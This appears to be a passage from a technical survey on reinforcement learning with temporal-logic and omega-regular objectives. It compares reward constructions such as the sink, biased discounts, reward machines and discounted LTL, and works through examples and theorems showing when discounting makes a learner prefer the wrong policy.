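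In the original experiments, Hahn and colleagues ran Q-learning on 21 small models with 3 to 122 states and confirmed the learned probability in each with a model checker. The probability was 0.823 on the small frozen lake, a slippery 16-cell grid where the agent has to reach a goal. In 19 of the 21 models the best probability is 1, so any ζ is correct in principle. The frozen lake is a reachability task, for which an automaton normally accepts only after the agent has reached the goal. Failing runs then contain no accepting transitions, so the probability of reaching the sink equals the probability of satisfying the objective. The results are therefore better evidence that Q-learning can learn to reach the sink than that ζ = 0.99 is large enough in general.

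The conference version, by Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2019), covered 24 models, the largest with 780,504 product states. The learned policies were optimal on all but one, where the loss was about 0.01.

The model "deferred" is designed so that the value of ζ affects the result. The agent makes a single choice between two chains of states. Chain a has accepting transitions all along it but ends in a component without any. Chain b has no accepting transitions until it reaches an accepting component at its end, so it satisfies the objective with probability 1. For each value of ζ, Hahn and colleagues trained the learner for 20,000 episodes of 80 steps and averaged the results of five such experiments.

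For small ζ, the learner estimated the same value for both chains, and the resulting policy satisfied the objective with probability 0.5. As ζ grew, the estimated value of chain a fell, and at some point this probability jumped from 0.5 to 1. The estimate for chain a reached its true value of 0 only at ζ = 0.9999.

The 0.5 comes from how Mungojerrie breaks ties. Two actions can have the same value even though always taking one of them would fail the objective, as with jumping and waiting in the corridor example. The tool therefore picks at random among actions whose values are close to the highest, so that it keeps taking the useful one. In "deferred", the same rule makes it choose each chain half the time. With 20 accepting transitions on chain a, the exact values differ by ζ²⁰, which exceeds 0.01 only when ζ is above about 0.79. The theorem holds for every ζ in this model, but in practice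 the gap has to be larger than the tolerance and the sampling noise.

### Paying the reward earlier

A large ζ makes the reward rare. On average, an agent with a perfect policy takes 1/(1 − ζ) accepting transitions to receive the reward, or 100 transitions at ζ = 0.99 and 10,000 at ζ = 0.9999. *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (2020) identifies this as the main drawback of the sink, because late rewards require long episodes. Later that year, in *Faithful and Effective Reward Schemes for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning of Omega-Regular Objectives*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020) derived two alternatives that rank policies in exactly the same order.

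The dense reward keeps the sink but pays 1 for every accepting transition, whether or not the coin ends the episode there. Each accepting transition leads to the sink with probability 1 − ζ, and a run can enter the sink only once. The expected number of visits to the sink is therefore 1 − ζ times the expected number of accepting transitions, which gives

sink probability = (1 − ζ) × expected total reward.

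Since 1 − ζ is a constant, neither the ranking of policies nor the threshold changes. The agent gets feedback from its first accepting transition onward, but the total reward is noisier because it depends on when the coin ends the run. At ζ = 0.99, a perfect policy earns 100 on average, with a standard deviation of about 99.5. With the original reward, it earns exactly 1 in every run that continues until the sink.

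The biased discount removes the sink and the coin. An accepting transition pays ζⁱ if the run has already passed i accepting transitions. A run with n of them earns

1 + ζ + … + ζⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − ζⁿ)/(1 − ζ),

and a run that accepts forever earns 1/(1 − ζ). This is what the dense reward pays on average over the coin flips. At ζ = 0.99, the failing path with 20 accepting transitions earns about 18.2 and a perfect run earns 100, the same ratio of 0.18 as before. Steps without an accepting transition cost nothing, unlike under ordinary discounting, so a slow but certain loop loses nothing by being slow. In exchange, the learning algorithm has to support a discount that applies at some transitions and not at others, which standard implementations may not offer.

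All three rewards still leave the learner with an undiscounted problem. Without an ordinary discount, Q-learning can converge to wrong values inside end components, and under the dense reward its values can grow without limit. Hahn and colleagues therefore add an ordinary discount factor γ close to 1. Combined with the biased discount, this gives a reward equivalent to one that Bozkurt and colleagues proposed in 2019.

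A large enough γ always preserves the optimal policy, but the general bound on γ is extremely conservative. For n states and probabilities that are fractions with numerators and denominators up to M, it requires 1 − γ to be less than 1 / ((n!)² · 2²ⁿ⁺³ · M^(2n²)). With three states and M = 10, that is about 5 × 10⁻²³.

*Exact Model-Free Policy Iteration for Co-safe LTL Planning* (Xuan and Wang, 2026) uses a discount only as a preliminary test. The method is for formulas that a finite part of a run can establish as true, but it also solves a problem of reaching a target, as with the sink. For a given policy, the learner first estimates discounted values to find the states from which the policy can never reach the target. It fixes the values of those states at 0, learns the others without a discount and then improves the policy. The final policy is exactly optimal if the estimates are accurate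 and the cut-off below which a value is treated as zero is less than the smallest positive discounted value, which the learner again does not know.

To compare the rewards, Hahn and colleagues ran Q-learning 207,900 times on 11 of their models, using more than 100 days of computing time. They set γ to 0.99999 and varied ζ, the exploration rate, the step size, and the number and length of episodes. For each reward and model, they kept the settings whose estimated value for the start state came within 5% of the maximum, then chose the fastest of these. A learner could make this selection without knowing the model. They then checked whether the chosen settings produced policies within 1% of the best satisfaction probability.

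| Reward | When it pays | Return of a run that would accept forever, ζ = 0.99 | Models where the selected setting failed the exact check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sink | once, on reaching the sink | 1 | 6 of 11 |
| Dense | 1 per accepting transition until the sink | 100 on average, varying widely | 7 of 11 |
| Biased discount | ζⁱ after i earlier accepting transitions | 100 | 2 of 11 |

The biased discount did best in this comparison, which Hahn and colleagues attribute to its lower variance. Among settings that passed both tests, it was also much faster on some models. On a grid with random wind, it took 4.28 seconds, compared with 52.28 for the sink reward and 56.57 for the dense reward. The sink reward was slightly faster on other models, and Hahn and colleagues judge the two about equal overall.

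The dense reward worked poorly with Q-learning. The algorithm updates each value toward the highest of several noisy estimates, so noise tends to push the values up. Some estimates for the start state were about 3.5 times too high. Choosing settings by their estimated value then favored those with the worst overestimates. Hahn and colleagues leave open whether other algorithms could make better use of the early rewards.

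They also tested the plain reward of 1 per accepting transition without ζ, which is known to be wrong in general. It was slower on most models, but its selected settings passed the exact check on all 11. In one of these models, the choice between the safe loop and the gamble with p = 0.9, the gamble maximizes the plain reward. The learner found the loop only because training stopped before the values converged. With enough more training, it would have switched to the gamble and satisfied the formula with probability 0.9 instead of 1.

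## A reward with two discount factors

The biased discount shrinks later rewards only when the run accepts, so between accepting transitions Q-learning has no discount at all. Bozkurt and colleagues discount every step, but more strongly at accepting states than elsewhere. Their reward uses a factor γ_B for the accepting states of the product and a larger factor γ for all other states, both below 1. If G is the return from the current state onward and G′ the return from the next state onward, then

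G = (1 − γ_B) + γ_B G′ in an accepting state,

G = γ G′ in any other state.

The agent therefore receives a reward of 1 − γ_B at each accepting state and zero elsewhere. The Q-learning update stays the same, except that the reward and the discount factor depend on the state.

The return always lies between 0 and 1. If a run ends in a win with probability 1 − γ_B at each accepting state and in a loss with probability 1 − γ at every other state, then a policy's expected return is its probability of winning. The factor γ_B corresponds to ζ in the sink construction, but the chance of a loss has no counterpart there.

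Bozkurt and colleagues let both factors approach 1 while (1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B) goes to 0, so losses must become rare faster than wins do. One way is to set 1 − γ = (1 − γ_B)², which pairs γ_B = 0.99 with γ = 0.9999.

### Why the value tends to the satisfaction probability

By the limit theorem, under this condition the value of every memoryless policy on the product tends to the policy's probability of meeting the Büchi condition. The theorem is proved by fixing a policy and examining where its runs settle.

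Take an accepting state that a run, once there, keeps revisiting forever. Let v be its value and n the average number of steps that the run spends elsewhere between two visits. If we ignore any rewards in between, we can only underestimate v, so

v ≥ (1 − γ_B) + γ_B γⁿ v.

(The number of steps is random, but the average of γ to a random power is at least γ to the average power.) Solving for v gives

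v ≥ (1 − γ_B)/(1 − γ_B γⁿ) ≥ 1/(1 + n(1 − γ)/(1 − γ_B)).

Since n does not depend on the discount factors, v tends to 1.

A successful run reaches such a state after m steps on average, and this delay multiplies its expected return by at least γᵐ, which also tends to 1. A failing run enters a region without accepting states after m′ steps on average and receives no reward from then on. Even if all its earlier states were accepting, its expected return would be at most 1 − γ_B^(m′), which tends to 0. The expected return therefore tends to 1 for successful runs and 0 for failing runs, so the value tends to the satisfaction probability.

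As with the sink, a threshold exists because there are finitely many deterministic memoryless policies. The discount factors are close enough to 1 once every policy's value differs from its satisfaction probability by less than half the smallest positive difference between two policies' probabilities.

### Slow success against fast failure

Below the threshold, the learner can prefer the wrong policy. Suppose γ = 0.9999 and γ_B = 0.99, and the learner is choosing between two policies. The first is certain to accept once every 100 steps, forever. In each 100-step round, the probability of a win is 0.01, and the probability of a loss during the other 99 steps is about 0.0099. A win and a loss are almost equally likely, so the policy's value is about 0.51.

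The second policy starts with an action that leads to a dead end with probability 0.4. Otherwise, it enters a loop that accepts once every 10 steps. The loop has a value of about 0.92, so the policy has a value of 0.6 × 0.92, or about 0.55. The learner therefore picks this policy, which fails 40% of the time, over one that never fails.

| γ | γ_B | Certain, accepts every 100 steps | Succeeds 60% of the time, accepts every 10 steps |
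|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 0.9999 | 0.999 | 0.09 | 0.32 |
| 0.999999 | 0.999 | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.60 |

Raising γ_B alone makes the problem worse, because wins become rarer while losses do not. Raising both γ and γ_B restores the right order, but only for loops of this length. At γ = 0.999999 and γ_B = 0.999, a guaranteed loop that accepts once every 1,000 steps has a value of about 0.50, again below that of the gamble.

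To choose safe values, a designer would have to know how long good policies take between accepting visits, how many accepting visits a policy can make before it fails, and how close the second-best satisfaction probability is to the best. As with ζ, these quantities depend on transition probabilities that the learner does not have. Chang and Bansal cite a proof that no discounted reward is safe in every environment, even when the objective is only to reach a target.

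Bozkurt and colleagues tested their reward on two grids of 20 cells. The robot moves in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. They used γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999 and trained for 100,000 episodes.

In the first study, the robot had to settle in a cell labeled a or in one labeled b and never enter a cell labeled c. The shortest route to a safe cell carries a 0.2 risk of slipping into an unsafe one. The learned policy takes another route and succeeds with probability 1. The estimated probabilities were somewhat off in two cells where the robot succeeds with probability 0.8, because each run from there earns about 1 or 0, which makes the estimates noisy. The problem with slow loops could not show up in this task, because a robot that has settled and made the right jump is in an accepting state at every step.

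In the second study, a robot in a nursery must repeatedly check on a baby and return to its charger while avoiding a danger zone. When it leaves the baby, there is a 0.1 probability that it bumps into the wall and wakes the baby, in which case it must notify an adult. The automaton has 47 states and the product has 940. The learned policy returns to the charger if the baby is asleep and takes the shortest path to the adult otherwise. With these discount factors, a loop that accepts once every 30 steps has a value of about 0.97, so the distortion was probably slight on such a small grid. Bozkurt and colleagues do not report results for other discount factors.

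### Discounting only at accepting visits

One remedy, suggested by the last row of the table, is to leave out the discount at ordinary steps. This idea followed a dispute over the original version of the first LDBA-based reward.

*Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Control Synthesis with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees* (Hasanbeig, Kantaros et al., 2019) uses one discount factor for all steps. Its automaton can have several accepting sets, and a run must visit each of them infinitely often. The agent earns a fixed reward r when it enters a set it has not yet visited in the current round. Once it has visited them all, a new round starts.

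They tried this on a 10 × 10 grid where a robot had to keep photographing a target and visiting a user without ever hitting an obstacle. When the robot's moves always worked, training for 260,000 episodes produced a policy that satisfies the formula with probability 1. When a fifth of its moves did not go as intended, every policy would eventually hit an obstacle, so all had satisfaction probability 0. Hasanbeig and colleagues consider it an advantage that their reward still favors policies that visit more of the accepting sets.

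Hahn and colleagues objected that the reward can miss a policy that satisfies the formula with certainty. In their counterexample, "left" leads to a loop with one reward every three steps. "Right" leads with probability q to a state with a reward at every step, and otherwise to a dead end. The discounted returns are

rγ²/(1 − γ³) for left and qr/(1 − γ) for right,

so left is better only if γ²/(1 + γ + γ²) is greater than q. For every γ below 1, that fraction is less than 1/3. If the gamble succeeds at least a third of the time, no such discount factor makes the learner choose the safe action.

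Hasanbeig and colleagues replied that their algorithm learns in episodes of limited length, so γ can equal 1. They calculated that as γ approaches 1, the return for left approaches 1/q times the return for right. However, they counted the same number of rewards for both actions, even though left needs three times as many steps to collect them and their episodes have a maximum number of steps. In an episode of 300 steps with q = 0.9, left earns 100 rewards and right earns 270 on average, so the objection still holds.

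*Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance* (Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening, 2019) presents a later version of the method that can avoid this problem. It allows the discount factor to be a constant η below 1 at steps with a reward and 1 at all other steps. Left is then worth r/(1 − η) and right only q times as much, so the learner chooses correctly for every η.

They present this discount as optional, but their main theorem depends on it. The theorem states that a policy with the highest expected reward also has the highest satisfaction probability. In the proof, the expected reward equals the satisfaction probability times a factor that is the same for all policies. With an ordinary discount factor of 0.99, this factor would be about 33r for left and 100r for right. With the η discount, it is r/(1 − η) for both. The theorem still requires η to be close to 1, because a run can collect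 some rewards before it fails.

Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, build their method on eventual discounting, which gives each run the same reward as the biased discount with ζ = γ.

Voloshin and colleagues give an error bound much like the one for the sink. Let V be a policy's value, p its satisfaction probability and O the average number of accepting visits in its failing runs. Then

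p ≤ (1 − γ)V ≤ p + O · ln(1/γ).

They conclude that the value-maximizing policy's satisfaction probability falls short of the best possible by at most 2 ln(1/γ) times the largest possible O. This bound holds for every γ, but the largest O can be infinite if policies may act at random. For example, if an accepting room has an exit to a dead end, a policy can take that exit with probability ε > 0 at each step. The policy always fails eventually, but it first makes 1/ε accepting visits on average, and this number grows without limit as ε approaches 0.

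The two inequalities above give a better bound on the loss. The best satisfaction probability is at most (1 − γ) times the value of the policy that achieves it. The value-maximizing policy has at least this value, and its own satisfaction probability is at most O · ln(1/γ) below (1 − γ) times its value. The loss is therefore at most O · ln(1/γ), where O is computed only for the value-maximizing policy.

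### What goes wrong without a discount between visits

Eventual discounting amounts to setting γ = 1 in the reward of Bozkurt and colleagues. This solves the problem of slow loops but can leave the values undetermined. Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues (2024) point out this problem in *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* and note that several methods use this setting.

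The Bellman equation says that the value of a state equals its reward plus the discounted average value of the next state. In their example, one action leads to an accepting state and the other to a non-accepting state, and the agent stays forever in whichever it reaches. The equations for these two states are

V(accepting) = (1 − γ_B) + γ_B V(accepting),

V(other) = V(other).

The only solution of the first equation is 1, but every number solves the second. If the table contains 2 for the non-accepting state, the agent goes there.

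Xuan and colleagues prove that, for a fixed policy, the correct solution is the equation's only solution if γ is less than 1. If γ = 1, this also holds if the value is 0 throughout every rejecting region, meaning a region that has no accepting states and that the run never leaves. Accepting regions need no such condition because the run keeps returning to accepting states, and each visit multiplies any error by γ_B.

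A table that starts at 0 meets the condition automatically, since updates in a rejecting region only replace 0 by 0. Xuan and Wang (2024), in *Convergence Guarantee of Dynamic Programming for LTL Surrogate Reward*, prove that repeated exact updates from such a table converge to the correct values of a fixed policy. When γ is less than 1, each update shrinks the largest error at least by the factor γ. When γ = 1, a single update may not shrink it at all, but h + 1 updates together do, where h is the number of non-accepting states outside the rejecting regions. Within h steps, a run has a probability of at least p_minʰ of reaching either an accepting state, where the discount reduces the error, or a rejecting region, where the error is already 0. Every h + 1 updates therefore multiply the largest error by at most

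1 − (1 − γ_B) p_minʰ.

This worst-case rate can be slow. With γ_B = 0.99, p_min = 0.1 and h = 10, it guarantees that the error falls to 1% of the largest value only after about 5 × 10¹³ updates.

While the agent learns, the method of Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening also estimates the highest probability of satisfying the formula. This part is not model-free, because it counts transitions. The estimates are stored in a table, which starts at 0 for automaton states from which the run can no longer be accepted and at 1 for all others. Each update replaces an entry with the highest average, across actions, of the entries for the possible next states. Because much of the table starts at 1, this certificate has the same problem as the trap in the corridor example.

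This works for a safety formula such as G ¬trap, because a violation sends the automaton into a state with value 0. The automaton for GF a has no such state, so every entry keeps its initial value of 1, even if the robot is stuck in a room where a never holds. Hasanbeig and colleagues rely on a proposition that the equation behind these updates has only one solution, but a table of zeros also solves it for GF a.

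Starting at 0 doesn't fully prevent wrong values in Q-learning either, because its update uses the best action in the next state instead of a fixed policy's action. The values can then be wrong in an end component that the agent can leave. Suppose a robot in a waiting room can wait or go. "Go" leads with probability 0.6 to a state where the robot accepts forever and otherwise to a dead end. The table already has the correct values for these two states, 1 and 0. The step size is 1 the first time an entry is updated and smaller after that.

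1. The robot tries "go" and happens to succeed, so the entry for "go" becomes 1.
2. Back in the waiting room in the next episode, it waits once. The entry for "wait" takes over the best value in the room, which is 1.
3. Further attempts bring the entry for "go" down to 0.6. The entry for "wait" stays at 1, since each wait replaces 1 by 1.

The robot now prefers to wait forever, and it succeeds with probability 0.

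When γ is below 1, each wait lowers the entry slightly, so the error eventually disappears. But at γ = 0.99999, the value used in the robot studies, the entry takes about 51,000 waits to fall from 1 to 0.6, even if every update completely replaces the old entry. A γ closer to 1 distorts the objective less but corrects such errors more slowly.

Chang and Bansal's convergence proof of October 2026 assumes that there are no waiting rooms. Let T(s) be the largest expected number of steps, over all policies, before a run from state s reaches the target or a dead end. Each step reduces the number remaining by one, so the average of T over the next states is at most T(s) − 1. If the error in every state is at most c · T(s), then after one exact update it is at most c · (T(s) − 1). Each exact update therefore multiplies the largest ratio of error to T(s) by at most 1 − 1/T_max, where T_max is the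 largest T(s). If T_max is 100, this ratio falls by at least 1% per update. In a waiting room T(s) is infinite, so the argument does not guarantee any reduction.

They also prove that, with probability 1, the policy that picks the action with the highest entry in each state eventually becomes exactly optimal. This result does not apply to the agent's behavior during training, which includes random exploratory actions.

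Chang and Bansal ran experiments on nine benchmark models, first merging the end components in the three that had them. The order of updates made a large difference. In one model, where the goal is 76 steps from the start, the estimate for the start state was still 0 after 280 million samples with updates in the usual order. The correct value is 1, and the variant that replays each episode backwards found it within 215 samples.

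This is less impressive than it looks, because in six of the nine models the best probability is 1. In those models, replaying a single successful episode backwards can copy the 1 from the goal to the start, even if the agent succeeded by luck. In a seventh model the correct value is 0.00002, so a table of zeros is already accurate. The remaining two models, with best probabilities of 0.551 and 0.5, are a better test. The backward variant needed about 10,000 and 10 million samples, respectively, to keep the error below 0.01, while the staged method of Palasamudram and colleagues did not manage this in 36 hours.

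In principle, the sink extends the result to any temporal-logic formula. It also breaks up every end component that relies on accepting transitions, because any accepting transition can now end the run. Waiting rooms and traps without accepting transitions remain, and the learner still has to merge them first.

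## Reward machines and the cost of discounting

The methods so far derive rewards from a formula's automaton. A designer can also write the rewards directly as an automaton. *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) introduced this format, called a reward machine. Each time the agent takes a step, the machine, which has finitely many states, reads the labels that now hold in the environment, moves to its next state and outputs a reward for that move.

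### Fetching coffee

The main example is an office on a grid. An agent moves one cell at a time, picks up coffee by stepping on a coffee cell and delivers it by stepping on the office cell. Some cells contain decorations, which break if the agent steps on them. The task is to deliver coffee without breaking any decorations, and its reward machine has four states.

| Machine state | Label of the new cell | Next machine state | Reward |
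|---|---|---|---|
| no coffee | coffee | has coffee | 0 |
| no coffee | decoration | broken | 0 |
| no coffee | anything else | no coffee | 0 |
| has coffee | office | delivered | 1 |
| has coffee | decoration | broken | 0 |
| has coffee | anything else | has coffee | 0 |
| broken or delivered | anything | the same state | 0 |

Suppose the agent crosses the office at step 3, reaches the coffee at step 8 and returns to the office at step 13. At step 3 the machine is in "no coffee", so the visit leaves it there and gives a reward of 0. Step 8 moves the machine to "has coffee", so the second visit to the office gives a reward of 1. A reward based only on the agent's position could not distinguish the two visits. If the learner treats the pair of cell and machine state as its state, as in a product MDP, the reward no longer depends on earlier steps and Q-learning works unchanged. The learner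 can also compute the reward the same step would have given in every other machine state, which speeds up learning.

A reward machine with one state is an ordinary reward function. More states let the reward depend on the past, but only as far as a finite memory allows. For example, no reward machine can make the reward grow with the number of coffees fetched so far if that number has no limit.

### Compiling a formula into a machine

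Reward machines are closely related to LTLf, the version of LTL for finite runs. It has the same operators, but every run has a last step, where X φ is false for every φ. One can therefore define a label "final" that holds only at the last step. Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2019), in *LTL and Beyond*, write the coffee task as

G ¬decoration ∧ F(coffee ∧ F office) ∧ G(coffee → G(office ↔ final)).

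The first part forbids breaking decorations, and the second requires the agent to get coffee and then go to the office. Under the third, once the agent has gotten coffee, it may be at the office only at the last step.

They compile such a formula in two steps.

1. Translate the formula into a deterministic automaton that accepts exactly the finite runs that satisfy it. In the worst case, this automaton is doubly exponential in the formula's length.
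2. Keep the automaton's states and pay a reward r on every transition into an accepting state.

The agent then receives r at each step where its run so far satisfies the formula. Without the third part, the run would continue to satisfy the formula after the delivery, and the agent would receive r at every later step until it broke a decoration. If a designer has several formulas with different rewards, the compiled machine runs all their automata together and adds up the rewards.

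The same compilation also fails for recurrence. On finite runs, GF charger only requires the agent to be at the charger at the last step, so the compiled machine rewards every visit, and maximizing that reward can again favor frequent visits over guaranteed ones.

### How a discount trades risk for time

The reward machine for the coffee task gives a reward of 1 at most once, so its expected return without discounting equals the probability of completing the task. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) allows a discount factor of 1, but Camacho and colleagues used 0.9 in their experiments. With a discount factor γ below 1, a delivery after n steps is worth γⁿ.

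If every move succeeds, the discount only makes the agent take the shortest safe path. If moves can fail, the agent accepts any additional risk of failure below 1 − γᵏ to save k steps. At γ = 0.9, it would accept up to a 19% risk of breaking a decoration to arrive two steps earlier.

A larger discount factor reduces this effect but does not remove it. At γ = 0.99, a route that is certain to succeed in 100 steps is worth about 0.37, while a route that succeeds 70% of the time in 10 steps is worth about 0.63. The certain route is worth more only when γ exceeds about 0.996, or about 0.9996 if it takes 1,000 steps. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* that most algorithms become less stable as γ approaches 1.

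### No discounted machine works in every environment

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) proved in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that no reward machine can offset the discount for all transition probabilities, even by giving larger rewards for late arrivals. This holds even when the objective is only to reach a goal. They call a translation from an objective to a reward optimality-preserving if it is computable and, whatever the transition probabilities, every policy that maximizes the reward also maximizes the probability of satisfying the objective. The translation may use the environment's states, actions and labels, but not its transition probabilities.

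The counterexample has four states: a start, a goal, a queue and a dead end. From the start, action a₁ leads to the goal with probability p and to the dead end otherwise. Action a₂ leads to the queue. At each step in the queue, the agent moves to the goal with probability q and otherwise stays. Once the agent reaches the goal or the dead end, it stays there forever.

Suppose some reward machine and some γ below 1 preserve optimality for all p and q. We can rescale the rewards to lie between 0 and 1.

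1. Set p = 1 and q = 0. Now a₁ always reaches the goal and a₂ never does. The return for going to the goal and staying there must therefore exceed the return for staying in the queue forever, by some amount ε > 0.
2. All rewards after step t together are worth at most γᵗ/(1 − γ). Choose t large enough to make this at most ε/4.
3. Make q positive, but so small that the agent almost certainly spends the first t steps in the queue. Runs that leave earlier can earn at most 1/(1 − γ), and a small enough q limits their contribution to ε/4. The expected return of a₂ is then at most ε/2 above the return for staying in the queue forever.
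4. Lower p slightly below 1, so that a₁ loses at most ε/4.

Action a₁ still has the higher expected return, by at least ε/4, but it reaches the goal with probability p < 1. Action a₂ reaches the goal with probability 1 because every agent eventually leaves the queue. This contradicts the assumption.

The proof compares the returns of whole runs and never uses the number of machine states, so the theorem also covers rewards that depend on the agent's entire history. The same argument works if the discount factor varies between states, as in the reward of Bozkurt and colleagues, as long as all the factors stay below some fixed number less than 1.

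For the simplest machine, which gives a reward of 1 on arrival at the goal, the loss can be large. With γ = 0.99, p = 0.1 and q = 0.001, action a₁ is worth 0.1 and a₂ about 0.09, so the learner chooses an action that fails 90% of the time over one that always succeeds.

Alur and colleagues note that a similar proof works for safety. Suppose a reward machine gives a reward of 1 − γ for each step before the agent enters a trap. One action leads straight to the trap with probability 0.1 and otherwise keeps the agent safe forever, so its value is 0.9. A second action leads to a room where the agent falls into the trap with probability 0.0001 per step. At γ = 0.99, the second action has a value of about 0.99, although an agent in the room is certain to fall into the trap eventually.

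### Why tuned methods can still be correct

The impossibility theorem shows that any machine and discount factor chosen before the environment is known will fail for some probabilities. This is compatible with the theorems of Hahn and colleagues and of Bozkurt and colleagues, which show that large enough parameters exist for any given environment.

In the four-state environment, for each positive q there is a γ that makes a₂ the better action, but no single γ works for every positive q. With p = 0.1 and q = 0.001, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.992 is enough. If q is 0.0001 instead, the value of a₂ is only about 0.01 at γ = 0.992, and γ has to exceed 0.9991 for a₂ to be better.

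Another way around the theorem is to change the environment, as the sink construction does. Alur and colleagues call such a change a sampling-based reduction if a program can simulate the new environment without knowing the old one's probabilities. A reduction is robust if nearly optimal policies for the reward are always nearly optimal for the objective. But Alur and colleagues prove that no sampling-based reduction from reachability or safety to discounted reward is robust.

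Discounting causes the impossibility, not the use of rewards. If a reward machine gives a reward of 1 at every step from the first visit to the goal onward, the long-run average reward equals the probability of reaching the goal. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) extends average-reward translations to every omega-regular objective.

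### Discounted LTL: making speed part of the objective

One response is to accept the discount and change the objective to match it. In *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL*, Alur and colleagues give each run a value between 0 and 1 instead of true or false. With a discount factor λ, F p has the value λⁿ if p first holds at step n, and G p has the value 1 − λⁿ if p first fails at step n. "And" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" subtracts the value from 1. The learner maximizes the expected value.

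By this measure, a route that succeeds 70% of the time in 10 steps is better than one that always succeeds but takes 100. This makes sense if delays are harmful, for instance when a medicine has to arrive quickly. If the designer only wants the robot to arrive, discounted LTL distorts the objective in the same way as a discounted reward.

Combining discounted operators can make the learner prefer a plan that violates the ordinary formula. Consider F goal ∧ G dry, where the agent should reach a goal and never get wet. With λ = 0.99, λⁿ and 1 − λⁿ are both about 0.5 at n = 69. Suppose the agent can walk through a puddle to the goal whenever it chooses. Its best plan using the puddle is to stay dry for 69 steps and then walk through, for a value of about 0.5. A dry detour of 100 steps satisfies the ordinary formula, but its value is only 0.37, so the learner chooses to get wet. Unlike the ordinary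 formula, the discounted form of GF charger gives higher values to runs that visit the charger at shorter intervals.

In return, the learner can have a PAC guarantee, meaning that it finds a nearly optimal policy with high probability after a number of samples that can be computed in advance. This is possible because the value of a run depends almost entirely on its early part. With λ = 0.99, whatever happens after the first 459 steps changes the value by at most 0.01, so the learner can treat the task as ending there. This proves that a learning algorithm exists, but the algorithm is impractical as it stands because it stores the whole history of labels, and even a single on/off label gives up to 2⁴⁵⁹ histories.

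Alur and colleagues get a much better result when all operators use the same λ. They compile the formula into a reward machine whose discounted return equals the formula's value on every run. Each machine gives a reward between 0 and 1 − λ per step, so the rewards from step n onward contribute at most λⁿ to the discounted return.

- For a single label p, the machine pays 1 − λ at every step if p holds at the first step, and 0 at every step otherwise.
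- For "not", each reward c becomes (1 − λ) − c.
- For "or", the new machine runs both old machines and pays so that its total matches the larger of their totals. It also records the gap between them. Once the gap reaches λⁿ, the machine with less can no longer catch up, and the new machine stops running it.

These rules, with similar ones for the temporal operators, always produce a machine with finitely many states, but the number of states can grow with λ. In the puddle example, the agent has to count to 69 at λ = 0.99 and to 693 at λ = 0.999.

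If the operators use different discount factors, finite memory may not be enough for an optimal policy. In one example, the agent waits in the starting state for a random time, then enters a room and chooses when to leave. The longer it waited, the longer it should stay in the room, so an optimal policy has to remember the waiting time, which has no upper limit. It is an open problem whether one can compute an optimal policy for such formulas, even when all transition probabilities are known.

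### Omega-regular reward machines: putting the long run first

The other response keeps the ordinary objective and adds it to the machine. Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2023), in *Omega-Regular Reward Machines*, describe a robot that patrols four corner rooms in the order A, B, C, D. A loose electrical wire hangs across the path from A to B. The robot can reach B the long way, through D and C, and then walk back. It can also try to fix the wire, which has a 1/5 probability of damaging the robot beyond use but otherwise clears the direct path. A reward machine gives a reward of 1 for each completed round.

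Suppose all paths between neighboring rooms are equally long and fixing the wire takes no time. A round takes six paths the long way and four by the short loop. The average reward per path is 1/6 for the safe policy and 0.8/4 = 1/5 for the risky one. The risky policy also has the higher discounted return for every discount factor. Raising γ helps when a machine gives a reward only once, as with the coffee, but not when it gives one for each round.

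An omega-regular reward machine is a reward machine in which the designer marks some transitions as accepting. The learner first maximizes the probability of taking accepting transitions infinitely often. Among the policies that achieve this maximum, it looks for the one with the highest discounted reward. If the transition that completes a round is accepting, the robot has to choose the safe patrol. The rewards can then express preferences. For instance, a robot that must deliver both coffee and mail may earn more for fetching the mail first, so that the coffee does not get cold.

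An optimal policy may not exist. Suppose the agent chooses a or b at every step and earns 1 for each a, but must choose b infinitely often. With a discount factor of 0.99, choosing a forever would earn 100 but violate the condition. The agent can satisfy the condition and get arbitrarily close to 100 by choosing a for a long time and b afterwards, but no policy that satisfies the condition earns exactly 100. The learner therefore aims for a policy that is nearly optimal in reward and fully optimal in satisfaction probability.

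Hahn and colleagues turn both goals into a single reward by running the product in two phases.

1. In the first phase, the agent collects the machine's ordinary rewards. After each step, the second phase begins with probability 1 − λ, where λ is the discount factor. The first phase lasts beyond n steps with probability λⁿ, so its expected total reward equals the discounted reward.
2. In the second phase, the ordinary rewards stop and the sink construction takes over, with its parameter ζ. The agent earns a large reward f, instead of 1, on reaching the sink.

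When ζ is close to 1, the total is approximately the discounted reward plus f times the satisfaction probability. To give satisfaction priority, f must exceed the largest possible difference in discounted reward divided by the gap between the best satisfaction probability and the next best. If the discounted rewards can differ by 5 and the gap is 0.2, f must be above 25. The designer now has to set two parameters, f and ζ, whose safe values depend on unknown probabilities.

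Hahn and colleagues ran Q-learning on nine models with 6 to 1,254 product states. Each learned policy's value matched the value a linear program computed from the true probabilities. In the patrol task, the robot learned to avoid the wire after 350,000 episodes, which took 165 seconds. They set ζ to only 0.5 for this task, which is safe in principle because the long way around succeeds with probability 1.

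### Rewarding the margin

Rewarding a run according to how much it satisfies its specification by can distort the objective even without a discount. *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* (Krsmanović and Finkbeiner, 2026) uses specifications with a numerical score called robustness, which is positive if a run satisfies the specification and negative if it violates it. For "stay at least 1 metre from the hazard", a run that never comes closer than 1.5 metres has robustness 0.5. A temporal behavior tree combines such conditions using nodes for doing one thing after another, doing several things at once or choosing between alternatives.

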